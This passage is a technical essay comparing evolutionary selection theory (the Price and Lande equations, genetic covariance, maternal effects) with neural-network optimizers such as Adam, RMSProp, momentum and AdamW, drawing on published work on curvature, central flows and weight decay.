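The equivalence theorems give this argument little extra support. They show that selection and gradient descent can take similar small steps, but not what either process will eventually produce. Genes also shape a brain that then learns for decades, so a genome may be more like the design of a training run than the weights of a finished network. Human evolution does show that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that pursue another, whether or not selection and gradient descent are mathematically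 similar.

Soubki and colleagues make a narrower comparison with the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues suggest that hitchhiking could similarly contribute to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behavior makes it behave badly in other ways. Their experiments show traits spreading without being named in the reward, but don't show this broader change. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait, which requires someone to have thought of the trait and found a way to score it.

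## Whether Adam's scaling acts like genetic covariance

A breeder measures the genetic covariance matrix G beforehand, so the forecast of the response to selection can be tested and found wrong. Adam's metric M would play the same role as G only if it matched a covariance or curvature that an engineer could measure separately, and if knowing that quantity helped forecast the course of training.

### How far ahead genetic variance can forecast

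According to *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations*, genetic variance may predict population divergence well over a few generations, but after that, selection on correlated traits increasingly limits divergence. The article therefore distinguishes a trait's evolvability, its expected response to a given strength of selection, from its conditional evolvability, its response when the other traits must stay fixed. In the earlier G, with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 1 off it, the first trait has an evolvability of 2. Its conditional evolvability is only 1, because half of its variance is tied to changes in the second trait.

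It is harder to tell whether G still matters after millions of years. In 1996 the evolutionary biologist Dolph Schluter compared the directions in which related species had diverged with the direction in which populations have the most genetic variance. In sticklebacks and several other vertebrates, species had tended to diverge close to that direction, though the tendency weakened with time. He could not rule out that the same selection had shaped both the species and the variance.

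In *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024) looked at how far traits had diverged, using a fossil dataset and a dataset on living organisms. Traits with higher evolvability had diverged more among populations and, to a lesser extent, among species.

This is surprising because ordinary evolvabilities allow very large changes. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* takes the median evolvability for traits of body form, 0.1%, and a median strength of selection of 0.9 (both scaled by the trait's mean). If both stayed constant, the trait would double in 770 generations. After a million generations, a lineage should have reached its best trait value long ago, whether its evolvability was high or low. *The paradox of predictability provides a bridge between micro- and macroevolution* (Tsuboi, Sztepanacz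 and colleagues, 2024) treats such links between short-term and long-term evolution as a paradox.

Holstad and colleagues propose that the optimum trait value keeps moving back and forth, too fast for populations to keep up. A made-up example shows why evolvability would then matter. Suppose a population's mean moves 1% of the way toward the optimum each generation. If the optimum takes 10,000 generations to swing there and back, the mean follows it almost completely, and doubling the genetic variance hardly matters. If the swing takes 100 generations, the mean covers only about 16% of the optimum's range. Doubling the variance raises this to about 31%, so populations at different points in the swing would differ about twice as much.

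If this explanation is right, the long-run forecast needs both G and a model of how the optimum moves, and the Lande equation does not supply that model. The model may also stop holding. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Unlocking the secrets of evolution* (2024), Christophe Pélabon, one of the researchers, says the results suggest the environment was relatively stable in the past, whereas climate change is now moving the optima. Cause and effect could also partly run the other way. James Stroud, a biologist at Georgia Tech who took no part in the study, suggests that selection that keeps changing direction may increase a trait's genetic variance.

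### Why squared gradients can miss curvature

The entries of Adam's M are η/√v, where v is the running average of a parameter's squared gradients. Frank concedes that this is not inverse curvature, but he also writes in his overview of algorithms that Adam's history builds a metric that captures aspects of curvature.

The argument that Adam's scaling reflects curvature relies on the Fisher information matrix, which for many models is close to the curvature of the loss. To compute this matrix, one samples answers from the model's predictions, takes the gradient for each answer and averages the products of each gradient's entries. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the answers in the training data instead, which is convenient because training already computes those gradients. Adam's v resembles the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix.

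The empirical Fisher matrix can differ greatly from the Fisher information matrix. Suppose a model with one weight w predicts that a coin will land heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The curvature of its loss and its Fisher information both equal p(1 − p), whatever the data are. If the coin is fair but the model predicts heads with p = 0.99, both equal 0.0099, while the empirical Fisher is ½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.99², or about 0.49, about fifty times as large. The two matrices agree once the model has learned that p = 0.5.

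Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature and that training is unlikely to meet the conditions under which it would. They add that the empirical Fisher can cause trouble even on simple problems. For instance, the loss ½(θ − 3)² has a curvature of 1 everywhere, so Newton's method goes straight to 3. Dividing the gradient by its square instead gives a step of 0.1 when θ is 10 away from the minimum and 10 when it is 0.1 away.

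*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also describes the empirical Fisher as much less useful than the true Fisher for measuring curvature.

Adam divides by the square root of v, which keeps the step from exploding near the minimum. In the same example, dividing the gradient by its own size gives a step of 1 at either distance, before the learning rate scales it. However, this step contains no information about the distance or the curvature.

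Adam also squares the average gradient of a minibatch, whereas the empirical Fisher averages the squared gradients of single examples. If half of the examples have a gradient of 1 and half have −1, the empirical Fisher is 1 at any batch size. Adam's v is about 1 with batches of one example and about 0.01 with batches of a hundred, so M grows tenfold although the loss surface has not changed.

### Adam as sign descent

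If dividing by √v mostly removes the gradient's size, what remains is its sign. Sign descent moves every parameter by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) splits Adam into this rule and a second factor that shortens the step where the gradient is noisy. If a parameter's gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then v settles at μ² + σ², and the average step is about

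η × sign(μ) / √(1 + σ²/μ²)

Without noise, the step is η. It shrinks to 0.71η when the noise is as large as the mean, and to 0.32η when the noise is three times the mean.

*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) tested how much the second factor matters by comparing Adam with two variants built from this split. Both performed very similarly to Adam, which suggests that the separate adjustment for each parameter is secondary.

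*Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) went further by removing the noise. Adam trains transformers, the networks behind language models, much better than SGD does. If this advantage came from damping noise, it should shrink as batches grow. The paper increased the batch size up to the full training set, where the gradient is exact, and the gap stayed as large or widened because Adam improved more than SGD did. Sign descent performed poorly with small batches but closed most of the gap with large ones. Sign descent also did better than a rule that rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length, so equalizing the parameters separately seems to help. The paper presents this as a clue to how Adam outperforms SGD, but does not explain why it works.

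Larger tests have since qualified the claim. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, which trained more than 1,300 language models, found that sign descent with momentum was faster than SGD but consistently worse than Adam, even after careful tuning. Sign descent is therefore a good first approximation to Adam, but something in Adam's averages of squared gradients improves on it.

Insofar as the approximation holds, M cannot behave like a covariance, because it cancels changes in the size of the force. If every gradient permanently doubles, Adam's steps lengthen briefly, then return to within 2% of their old size after 3,000 steps at the default settings.

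### Training at the edge of stability

Sign descent describes single steps. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) studies the path that many steps trace out, and in its results curvature matters again. Every gradient is computed on the whole training set, so the steps involve no randomness. The paper covers plain gradient descent first, then RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

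The sharpness S is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. In a valley with loss ½Sx², each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01 and S = 190, the factor is −0.9, so x jumps from one side of the valley to the other while getting closer to the bottom. With S = 210, the factor is −1.1, and the jumps grow. They grow whenever S is above 2/η, which is 200 here.

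Textbook theory assumes that training stays below this boundary. In one of the runs, on a small image network with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The network began to oscillate and its loss rose, as the formula implies. But training did not diverge. The sharpness fell back below 200, the oscillations died down, and the cycle started again. For the rest of the run, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell over the long term. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

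The sharpness falls because curvature varies from place to place. Suppose the loss is ½yx², a valley whose walls get steeper as y increases. The slope in y is zero on the valley floor, where x = 0, and 0.005 at both x = 0.1 and x = −0.1. A downhill step from either wall therefore lowers y, so a network that keeps jumping between the walls drifts toward where they are less steep.

For a general loss, let σ² be the variance of the jumps. Averaging the gradient over them gives an equation for the middle of the path:

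dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

The first term is ordinary descent. The second is a pull toward lower sharpness that gets stronger as the jumps get larger. Cohen and colleagues do not fit σ² to the run. Since the sharpness stays near 2/η, they solve for the one value of σ² at which this pull exactly cancels training's tendency to raise S:

σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S)/|∇S|²

In the same run, a second direction reached the boundary at around step 3,600. When the network oscillates in several directions, σ² becomes a covariance matrix Σ of the oscillations, and the pull becomes ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of its entries weighted by those of Σ. Three requirements determine Σ: no curvature may rise above 2/η, the network oscillates only in directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and Σ must be a valid covariance matrix. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting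 equation a central flow.

Nobody has yet explained why sharpness tends to rise. The central flow takes the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness as given, and describes how gradient descent behaves under them.

### What RMSProp's scaling adapts to

To see how the scaling enters, Cohen and colleagues first give RMSProp a single step size η/√v for the whole network, where v averages the squared length of the gradient. If the step is too long for the current valley, the network oscillates. Oscillation makes the gradients larger, v rises, and the step gets shorter. The step size therefore settles around

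η/√v = 2/S

which is the longest stable step. At a sharpness of 400 it is 0.005, whatever learning rate the engineer chose.

The learning rate η still matters, because it controls how large the oscillations are and so how strongly they pull the network toward lower sharpness. For this reason, a higher η often slows training at first, but the network trains faster later, when it is in a flatter region where 2/S is larger. When the researchers kept the step size at 2/S but removed the pull toward flatter regions, training was slower in the long run.

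Full RMSProp has a separate step size for each parameter. Its v depends on past gradients, but in the experiments it usually settled, after some time at the edge of stability, close to a value that depends only on the current parameters. Let P be the inverse of the metric, M⁻¹. The settled P is the diagonal matrix that minimizes

tr(P) + (1/η²)∇LᵀP⁻¹∇L, subject to 2P − H having no negative eigenvalues

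The condition keeps every direction stable. The trace of P is the sum of the reciprocals of the step sizes, so minimizing it favors large steps. The second term is how fast the loss falls, so minimizing it slows training. In the experiments, a metric that minimized only the trace would have lowered the loss faster than RMSProp's own metric. The second term matters less at higher learning rates.

On the narrow ridge from Frank's discussion of Newton's method, the curvatures are 100 in x and 1 in y. If we ignore the second term, P has 50 and 0.5 on its diagonal, so M has 0.02 and 2. These are twice the entries of Newton's metric, which puts the steps at the limit of stability.

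So RMSProp adapts to curvature, although it never computes a second derivative. Kunstner and colleagues' objection still applies to the squared gradient at a single point. The information about curvature comes from the oscillations, whose size depends on how the step size compares with the valley's width. On a straight slope the network does not oscillate, and M reflects only the gradient's size.

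RMSProp also cannot adjust for a tilted valley, because its metric is diagonal. Take the loss ½(x² + 1.8xy + y²), which has a curvature of 1.9 along the diagonal x = y and 0.1 along the diagonal x = −y. Newton's method multiplies the slope by about 0.5 in the steep direction and by 10 in the flat one. The smallest stable P has 0.95 in both diagonal entries, so RMSProp multiplies the slope by about 1.05 in every direction. A genetic covariance matrix could represent this tilt in its off-diagonal entries.

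### How close the predictions came

Cohen and colleagues ran each optimizer and its central flow from the same starting point. They tested three kinds of image network and three kinds of sequence network, with two loss functions. The flow's parameters generally stayed close to the optimizer's, much closer than those of the usual equation, which leaves out the oscillations. The flows also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillations in each direction, although the individual jumps looked erratic.

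Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extended central flows to full Adam and AdamW and measured their accuracy. They trained three small networks, with about 31,000 to 157,000 parameters, on 5,000 images, using the standard decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 for Adam. On two of the networks, flows that included the oscillations stayed 20 to 30 times closer to Adam's real path than the usual equation did. On the third, a convolutional network, they were about six times closer.

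Most of these predictions ran from 1,000 steps before the network reached the edge of stability to 3,000 steps after, so they covered the transition too. The sharpness, measured after Adam's rescaling, stayed within a few percent of the predicted limit, which is 38/η instead of 2/η because of Adam's momentum.

In a longer run with gradient descent, the predicted path's error rose about tenfold when a second direction reached the edge and doubled when a third did, though it was still less than a tenth of the usual equation's error. Cohen and colleagues found larger errors at high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks whose response has sharp corners. The flows were also less accurate with cross-entropy, the loss language models use, than with squared error. Neither paper proves that the flows track the optimizer, and both cover only training without minibatches.

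These are predictions in the full sense because the equations use the starting point, the loss function and the settings, and a real run could have followed a different path. But solving the equations takes more computation than running the optimizer.

### A covariance in the wrong place

Frank suggests that Adam's past positions can stand in for a population. We can check this with the central flow, where Σ is the covariance of the optimizer's positions around its average path. If M acts like a genetic covariance matrix, it should resemble Σ.

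It does not. When v has settled, Cohen and colleagues' equations imply that the variance of each parameter's oscillation is

(η²/4)(1 − g²/v)

where g is that parameter's gradient at the middle of the path. Where the oscillations dominate, g² is small compared with v, and every parameter has about the same standard deviation, η/2. On the ridge, M is a hundred times larger for y than for x, but the two parameters vary equally. The same calculation with Regis and Chewi's equations for Adam gives η/38 for every parameter.

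Σ appears in the force instead. The central flow replaces the slope at one point with the average slope over all the positions the network jumps between, and this averaging produces the pull toward flatter regions. The Lande equation averages in a very similar way for normally distributed traits, because its β is the slope of log *mean* fitness, and the mean is taken over the whole population. A population on a peak that is narrow at one end and broad at the other is therefore also pulled toward the broad end, where fewer of its members lie off the peak.

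This supports part of Frank's idea, since an optimizer's recent history averages the slope as a scattered population would. In a population, though, variation among members both averages the slope and, to the extent that it is heritable, scales the response. In RMSProp, the spread of positions only averages the slope, and a separate quantity built from squared gradients scales the response.

### Two kinds of feedback

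The difference matters most over many steps, because the changes M produces also alter M. Selection uses up the variance it acts on, as in the three-variant example, and the population then depends on mutation or migration for new variance.

Adam's M also shrinks when the force is strong, but it recovers without any outside supply. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been steady at 10 and drops to 1. At the default settings, √v falls from 10 to about 6.1 after a thousand steps and 1.3 after five thousand, so M becomes almost eight times as large. Adam recomputes its scaling from the gradients it receives, and past steps don't deplete it, however large they were.

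Curvature also affects the two metrics differently. In an asexual population at a fitness peak, with normally distributed, fully heritable traits and log fitness of curvature s, weak selection reduces the trait variance G by roughly sG² per generation. Mutation adds a constant amount, V, so the variance settles where the two are equal, at G = √(V/s). Quadrupling the curvature therefore halves G, whereas for RMSProp on an untilted valley it cuts M to a quarter. By this rough calculation, Frank's phrase "inverse curvature" partly fits both metrics, but the same change in the surface would alter them by different amounts.

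A theory that uses G to forecast more than a few generations has to model how selection removes variance and how mutation, migration and recombination restore it. Holstad and colleagues' explanation also includes the movement of the optimum. For Adam, a theory has to model how large steps cause oscillations, how the oscillations raise v, which shrinks the steps, and how they also move the network to regions of lower curvature. The central flow includes all three effects, which is why it can forecast thousands of steps.

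The central flow fits easily into Frank's law, with the pull toward flatter regions as part of either f or b. But the law takes M as given at each step and has no equation for the next M. Cohen and colleagues derived such an equation from the update rule and the shape of the loss, without using the Price equation. Their method does not yet cover minibatches, where v contains sampling noise as well as oscillation, and they are unsure whether SGD oscillates around a path that a single deterministic equation could describe.

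## Whether momentum is separate from the force

Adam computes both its metric and its momentum from past gradients. But Frank classifies momentum as bias, which he describes as change "not caused by the directly acting forces". That classification is right only if a force no longer counts as a force after its step.

### Unrolling the running average

The average mₜ₋₁ contains every earlier gradient, with weights that shrink by a factor of u per step:

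mₜ₋₁ = (1 − u)(gₜ₋₁ + u·gₜ₋₂ + u²·gₜ₋₃ + …)

Substituting this sum into Frank's bias for plain momentum, γ = ηu·mₜ₋₁, and writing M for his metric, η(1 − u)I, gives

γ = uM·gₜ₋₁ + u²M·gₜ₋₂ + u³M·gₜ₋₃ + …

When momentum is unrolled, each term is a past force multiplied by the same metric, and older forces get less weight. Adam's history term, which Frank puts in Cβ instead, unrolls in the same way. Its β is u·gₜ₋₁ + u²·gₜ₋₂ + …, and the current metric rescales the whole sum.

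With momentum, a single gradient of 1 moves the parameter by a total of η over time, whereas plain gradient descent would make the same move immediately. In Frank's split, when u = 0.9, the first tenth of this move is force and the other nine tenths are bias.

Under a steady gradient, bias supplies 90% of every step, but the parameter still moves along the same line and at the same speed as it would under plain gradient descent. If the average started at zero, the parameter stays about nine steps behind.

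The 90% depends on counting force one step at a time. Suppose we treat several steps as one long step, and count as force everything that comes from gradients computed during it. Only movement left over from earlier gradients is then bias. For a constant gradient and u = 0.9, the shares are as follows (the calculation is not Frank's):

| Steps counted as one | Share of movement that is bias |
|---|---|
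| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% |

With small minibatches, the running average also contains sampling noise from earlier steps. Frank defines bias as deterministic, so strictly that noise would belong in ξ, even though it enters the update one or more steps late.

### When plain SGD does the same job

Real gradients change as the network's weights change, so the lag could matter. Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* that it matters little when the learning rate η is small. They compared SGD with and without momentum at the same η, using the averaged form of momentum.

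Their first theorem covers a number of steps proportional to 1/η, which is enough for the parameters to move far. For any smooth measurement of the network, such as its test loss, the averages over many runs with and without momentum differ by at most a constant times √(η/(1 − u)). Cutting the learning rate η a hundredfold therefore cuts the bound tenfold. The theorem allows the gradient noise to grow as η falls, as happens when the batch size and learning rate are reduced together.

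The second theorem covers much longer runs, of about 1/η² steps. The best solutions of a large network often form a connected valley floor, and noise makes the network drift slowly along it. As η approaches zero, the drift has the same distribution with and without momentum, so momentum doesn't change which solutions the network tends to reach.

Averaging gradients makes single steps smoother but removes little of the noise that builds up in the parameter's position over many steps. If the gradient is a constant plus independent noise, momentum with u = 0.9 cuts the variance of each step by a factor of 19. But the average only spreads each random error over later steps, and nearly all of the error is still added to the parameter. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the variance of the parameter's position after 1,000 steps is only about 1% lower than without momentum.

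The experiments mostly agree with this. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They searched for the best learning rate with momentum and then gave plain SGD the equivalent rate. The two methods performed comparably at a batch size of 1,024, but momentum was clearly better with much larger batches. They also fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa-large, on five tasks with 512 examples per class. The scores with and without momentum were equal on two tasks and differed by at most 0.7 points on the others.

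To find out why momentum does better with large batches, they trained a smaller image network with a batch size of 512, at which momentum had a lead. They then divided the learning rate by a factor ℓ, took ℓ times as many steps, and amplified the gradient noise to keep its total effect about the same. These changes reduced only the effect of curvature. As ℓ increased, momentum's lead disappeared, so the lead had come from reducing the problems caused by curvature rather than from averaging out noise.

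In a steep valley, the bias can determine whether training succeeds. With curvature 100 and η = 0.03, plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by −2 at each step, so it diverges. Momentum with u = 0.9 and the same η also swings back and forth, but the swings shrink by about 5% per step because the old gradients come from the opposite wall and partly cancel the new one.

### The loss that momentum in effect follows

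When the learning rate is neither very small nor large, one can use backward error analysis to calculate what momentum changes. This method starts from the steps an algorithm takes and looks for a slightly different problem that those steps solve more accurately than the original one. For an optimizer, that problem is often a modified loss.

For momentum the derivation is short. (In it, m averages slopes of the loss, so each step is −ηm.) If the learning rate is small, the parameters move by about −η∇L per step, so k steps ago they were near θ + kη∇L. The gradient there was about ∇L + kηH∇L, where H is the loss's Hessian. Momentum gives that gradient a weight of (1 − u)uᵏ, and with these weights the average age of a gradient is u/(1 − u) steps. Therefore

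m ≈ ∇L + η · u/(1 − u) · H∇L

Since H∇L is half the gradient of |∇L|², m is approximately the gradient of

L̃ = L + ηu/(2(1 − u)) · |∇L|²

Momentum is close to plain gradient descent on a loss with an added penalty on steep slopes. With u = 0.9, the penalty is 4.5η|∇L|². Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, prove that the two paths stay within a constant times η² of each other for a fixed amount of training. The penalty may push the network toward flatter solutions, though they note mixed evidence on whether these work better on new data.

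In a bowl-shaped valley, the penalty makes momentum descend a little faster, because the old gradients come from higher up, where the walls are steeper. For curvature S with ηS = 0.01 and momentum u = 0.9, the formula gives a descent 9% faster than plain gradient descent, and solving the update exactly gives 11%. Frank's split assigns about 91% of each step to bias. If we instead count a full gradient-descent step as force and only the remainder as bias, bias is 10% of the step.

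*Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) gives a stronger result. With full batches and a small enough learning rate, gradient descent with momentum converges exponentially fast to a state where it is exactly plain gradient descent on a modified loss. The modified loss has zero gradient at the same points as the original, and the same number of upward-curving and downward-curving directions at each, so momentum can change the path but does not create or remove minima.

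"Small enough" is quite strict, however. When the running average starts at zero, as it normally does, they prove that position and step number determine the next step if

η(1 − u)S ≤ (1 − √u)²

where S is the largest curvature. With u = 0.9 this means ηS of at most about 0.026, whereas plain gradient descent remains stable up to 2. Beyond the limit, the rewriting can fail even in a simple bowl.

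For example, let ηS = 1 and start a run at x = 1. Its next positions are 0.9, 0.72, 0.49, 0.23, −0.03 and −0.26, so it overshoots the bottom. With a slightly gentler curvature, the run would be exactly at the bottom after five steps and would keep moving, whereas a run that started at the bottom would stay there. The two runs would then have the same position, the same step number and zero force, but different next steps, which no loss function of position could explain.

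At these learning rates, momentum is a separate variable, and predicting the next step requires knowing its value, even though it consists entirely of earlier forces.

### Adam's two memories

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, applied backward error analysis to both of Adam's memories, the average of gradients and the average of squared gradients. For full-batch Adam with a negligible ε, the modified loss is

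L̃ = L + η · (β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)) · ‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Each parameter then moves down the slope of L̃, divided by the size of its original gradient.

The sign of the added term depends on which of Adam's two running averages has the longer memory. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been shrinking. The older, larger gradients make the numerator of Adam's step too big, which lengthens the step. They also make √v too big, which shortens it. If β₂ is greater than β₁, as it is in nearly all practical training, the second effect is larger. Adam then takes shorter steps where slopes are getting gentler and longer steps where they are getting steeper. The added term therefore favors steep slopes, whereas momentum by itself does the opposite.

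At Adam's default settings the bracket is 9 − 999 = −990, so with η = 0.001 the coefficient is about −1, which is not a small correction. The derivation treats the gradient as nearly constant over Adam's memory, but a parameter can move by as much as 1 in the roughly thousand steps that v covers. The formula is therefore more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The constant ε can reverse the sign. When ε is much larger than the squared gradients, which may happen late in training, Adam's denominator hardly varies, so Adam behaves like plain momentum and penalizes steep slopes.

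Cattaneo and colleagues first checked the approximation on a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With β₂ lowered to 0.95, the approximation's path stayed close to Adam's for 100 passes through the data. They then used full-batch Adam to train ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Raising β₂ increased the sum of absolute slopes and lowered accuracy on new images, while raising β₁ had the opposite effects. Simple convolutional networks and vision transformers gave similar results.

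These are real predictions because the slopes could have changed the other way, but the tests are narrower than ordinary practice. The researchers trained without minibatches and avoided settings with β₁ and β₂ far apart, where the loss tends to spike. They compared the highest slopes after the initial phase rather than the final slopes. They also concede that their account is incomplete for transformers, on which Adam often generalizes better than SGD.

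Cattaneo and Shigida's article on memory extends the analysis to AdamW, where the same comparison of β₁ and β₂ determines the sign, and to Lion, which was discovered by an evolutionary search. Lion uses only the sign of a momentum average, and a small change in an average seldom changes its sign, so the memory term nearly vanishes. Cattaneo and Shigida suggest that this partly explains why other researchers found Lion better than AdamW on some tasks, but they ran no experiments to test it.

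Adam also shows that Frank's bias term does not contain all the effects of history. At the usual settings, the metric's memory is longer than the bias term's and outweighs it.

### Momentum in evolving populations

Biologists also describe a form of momentum in evolution. In 1989, Mark Kirkpatrick and Russell Lande modelled traits that depend on both an animal's genes and its mother's traits. According to *Maternal effects may alter the course of evolutionary change*, the resulting time lags keep a trait evolving even after selection stops.

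Such effects can pass down many generations. *How to Account for Past Selection When Maternal Effects Are Cascading* gives an example from rats, where daughters of mothers that lick and groom their pups a lot grow up to do the same, partly for non-genetic reasons. *The more you get, the more you give* applies the Kirkpatrick–Lande model to measured effects of this kind on egg size and offspring body size, and describes the model as well supported by theory and evidence.

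In a simplified example of the mechanism, each animal's trait equals its own genetic contribution plus half its mother's trait. If the genetic contribution averages 5, the trait settles at 10, because 5 + ½ × 10 = 10. Suppose selection then acts for one generation, and the animals that breed average 11, with the extra 1 coming entirely from their genes. Their offspring average 6 + ½ × 11 = 11.5. If selection then stops, the genetic contribution stays at 6, but the following generations average 11.75, 11.875 and so on, approaching 12.

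In the first generation, Price's selection term is 1 and his transmission term is 0.5. From then on every animal has the same fitness, so the selection term and Cβ are both zero. The increases of 0.25, 0.125 and so on consist entirely of γ, the average difference between offspring and their mothers. The weights fall geometrically, as in an optimizer's running average, with ½ in place of u.

*Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (Harper and Safyan, 2020) adds an optimizer's momentum directly to the replicator equation, a standard model in which strategies spread according to their fitness, and interprets it as memory between generations. Momentum made populations converge faster. In rock-paper-scissors, where the mix of strategies normally cycles endlessly, it made the population either settle at the equilibrium or move away from it, depending on the amount and kind of momentum. Without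 momentum the cycles neither grow nor shrink, so a small amount of it can decide the outcome.

The maternal example differs from an optimizer's momentum when we count over longer steps. If we treat all the generations from 10 to 12 as a single step, the covariance between the original animals' traits and their fitness is still 1, and the other 1 is still transmission, because the descendants differ from their ancestors. This part of the change is a fact about how mothers affect their young. With momentum under a steady gradient, counting a thousand steps as one reduces the bias from 90% of the movement to less than 1%, without changing the algorithm. The running average is a real part of the algorithm, but whether we call it bias or force depends mostly on how long a step we choose.

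## Whether weight decay acts as a constant bias

Weight decay seems to fit Frank's definition of bias better than momentum does. Its pull on the parameters, −ηλθ, contains no gradient, so it would be the same if the loss surface were flat. Frank calls it a "static force", although he counts it as bias. But the pull changes during training because it is proportional to θ, and its effect on a network depends on the rest of the optimizer.

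### Shrinking before or after selection

In the three-variant example, a shrinkage of 10% gave γ = −0.2 and Cβ = −0.033. If every variant shrinks by the same fraction k, then Cβ = −k × Mf, which is the shrinkage of the gain that selection has just produced (here, 10% of 1/3). Price's convention therefore treats the shrinkage as coming after selection. Frank's form for a single vector sets Cβ to zero, so only the old value shrinks, as if the shrinkage came before selection.

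In the population, shrinking before or after selection gives the same total as long as each variant keeps its fitness, because shrinking first also narrows the spread that selection acts on. A single θ has no spread to narrow, so the order changes the result. Starting from θ = 2 with M = 2/3 and f = 1/2, shrinking before the step gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.333 = 2.133, while shrinking after it gives 0.9 × 2.333 = 2.1.

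Shrinking the old value and shrinking the result after the step are two different algorithms. The usual one shrinks the old value, so Frank is right to set Cβ to zero. The choice hardly matters in practice, because at a typical ηλ of 0.0001, shrinking after the step would reduce the force's contribution by 0.01%.

The order can matter more for animals, whose fitness may depend on their size after shrinking. If fitness rises by 1/2 per unit of size after shrinking, selection adds only 0.27 and the mean ends at 2.07 instead of 2.1.

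### Inside or outside Adam's scaling

Engineers can also shrink parameters by adding a penalty, ½λ|θ|², to the loss. The gradient of this penalty is λθ, so in plain gradient descent, adding the penalty gives the same step as weight decay. Frank's weight-decay rule, Δθ = η(∇U − λθ), describes both.

In Adam they differ, because the slope of a penalty becomes part of the gradient, and Adam rescales it along with everything else. AdamW applies the decay separately. Leaving out momentum, the two updates are

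Penalty: Δθ = M(f − λθ)
AdamW: Δθ = Mf − ηλθ

The earlier worked step had M = diag(0.01, 0.1), f = (1, 0.1) and η = 0.01. Suppose both parameters equal 1 and λ = 0.1. Holding M fixed, the steps are as follows (the numbers are made up for illustration):

| Rule | Pull toward zero | Whole step |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | (0.001, 0.01) | (0.009, 0) |
| AdamW | (0.001, 0.001) | (0.009, 0.009) |

The penalty pulls the second parameter ten times as hard as the first because the second parameter's gradients have been smaller. In this case the pull cancels the force completely and the parameter stops. AdamW shrinks both parameters at the same rate. In a real run the penalty would also change M, since its slope enters the average of squared gradients. Regis and Chewi note that the penalty also passes through the momentum average.

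Moving the decay from one side of M to the other changes the algorithm, whereas the earlier disputes over what to call force and what to call bias concerned different labels for the same update. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that unless M is a multiple of the identity matrix, no choice of penalty strength makes the two rules equivalent. If M were fixed, AdamW's decay would match a penalty that weighted each parameter by the inverse of its entry in M. In the example, this penalty is ½(0.1θ₁² + 0.01θ₂²), so the parameter with the larger gradients gets the larger penalty. Adam's M changes at every step, so no fixed penalty matches AdamW's decay.

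Loshchilov and Hutter compared the penalty with decoupled decay in 2017 by training a 26-layer network on CIFAR-10 images. Adam's best results were about the same with a penalty as without one. Adam with decoupled decay (AdamW) did substantially better and rivaled SGD, which Adam had usually trailed on such tasks. In longer runs, the error on new images was about 15% lower in relative terms (for example, 3.4% instead of 4%). They found a similar gain on a downsampled version of ImageNet. The advantage remained when they compared networks with similar training loss, so it didn't come only from fitting the training images better.

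The FMB form shows this distinction clearly, but it didn't lead to AdamW. Eight years before Frank's paper, Loshchilov and Hutter wrote the update in their proofs as a matrix M times a gradient, with decay as a separate term.

### Where the parameters come to rest

A constant pull toward zero should leave parameters short of their best values. In Frank's setting, where performance is −½h(θ − 1)², gradient descent with decay settles at h/(h + λ). Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, proves that it converges to this point from any start if the learning rates are small enough and add up to infinity. When λ is small, the shortfall is about λ/h, the strength of the decay divided by the strength of the force.

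Biologists know a very similar result as mutation–selection balance. Suppose a working gene breaks by mutation with probability μ per generation, and that carriers of a broken copy have a fitness lower by s. Mutation multiplies the frequency of working copies by 1 − μ each generation, which is exactly what weight decay does to a parameter. While broken copies are rare, selection removes a fraction s of them per generation, so their frequency q settles where sq = μ:

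q = μ/s

With μ = 0.00001 and s = 0.01, one copy in a thousand is broken, which is again the strength of the bias divided by the strength of selection. At this frequency, selection removes 0.00001 from the frequency of broken copies each generation and transmission adds the same amount. Price's equation also holds at every other frequency, so finding the balance requires knowing from the genetics how each term changes with q.

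The timing of the bias is also easier to see here. If broken copies kill their carriers before adulthood, newborns carry them at frequency μ and no adults carry them.

The parallel does not hold for AdamW. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a minimum of the original loss subject to every parameter staying between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. If the loss is non-convex, the guarantee is only that the limit meets the standard first-order conditions for this constrained problem. The proof requires β₁ ≤ β₂ and learning rates that never increase and have an infinite sum.

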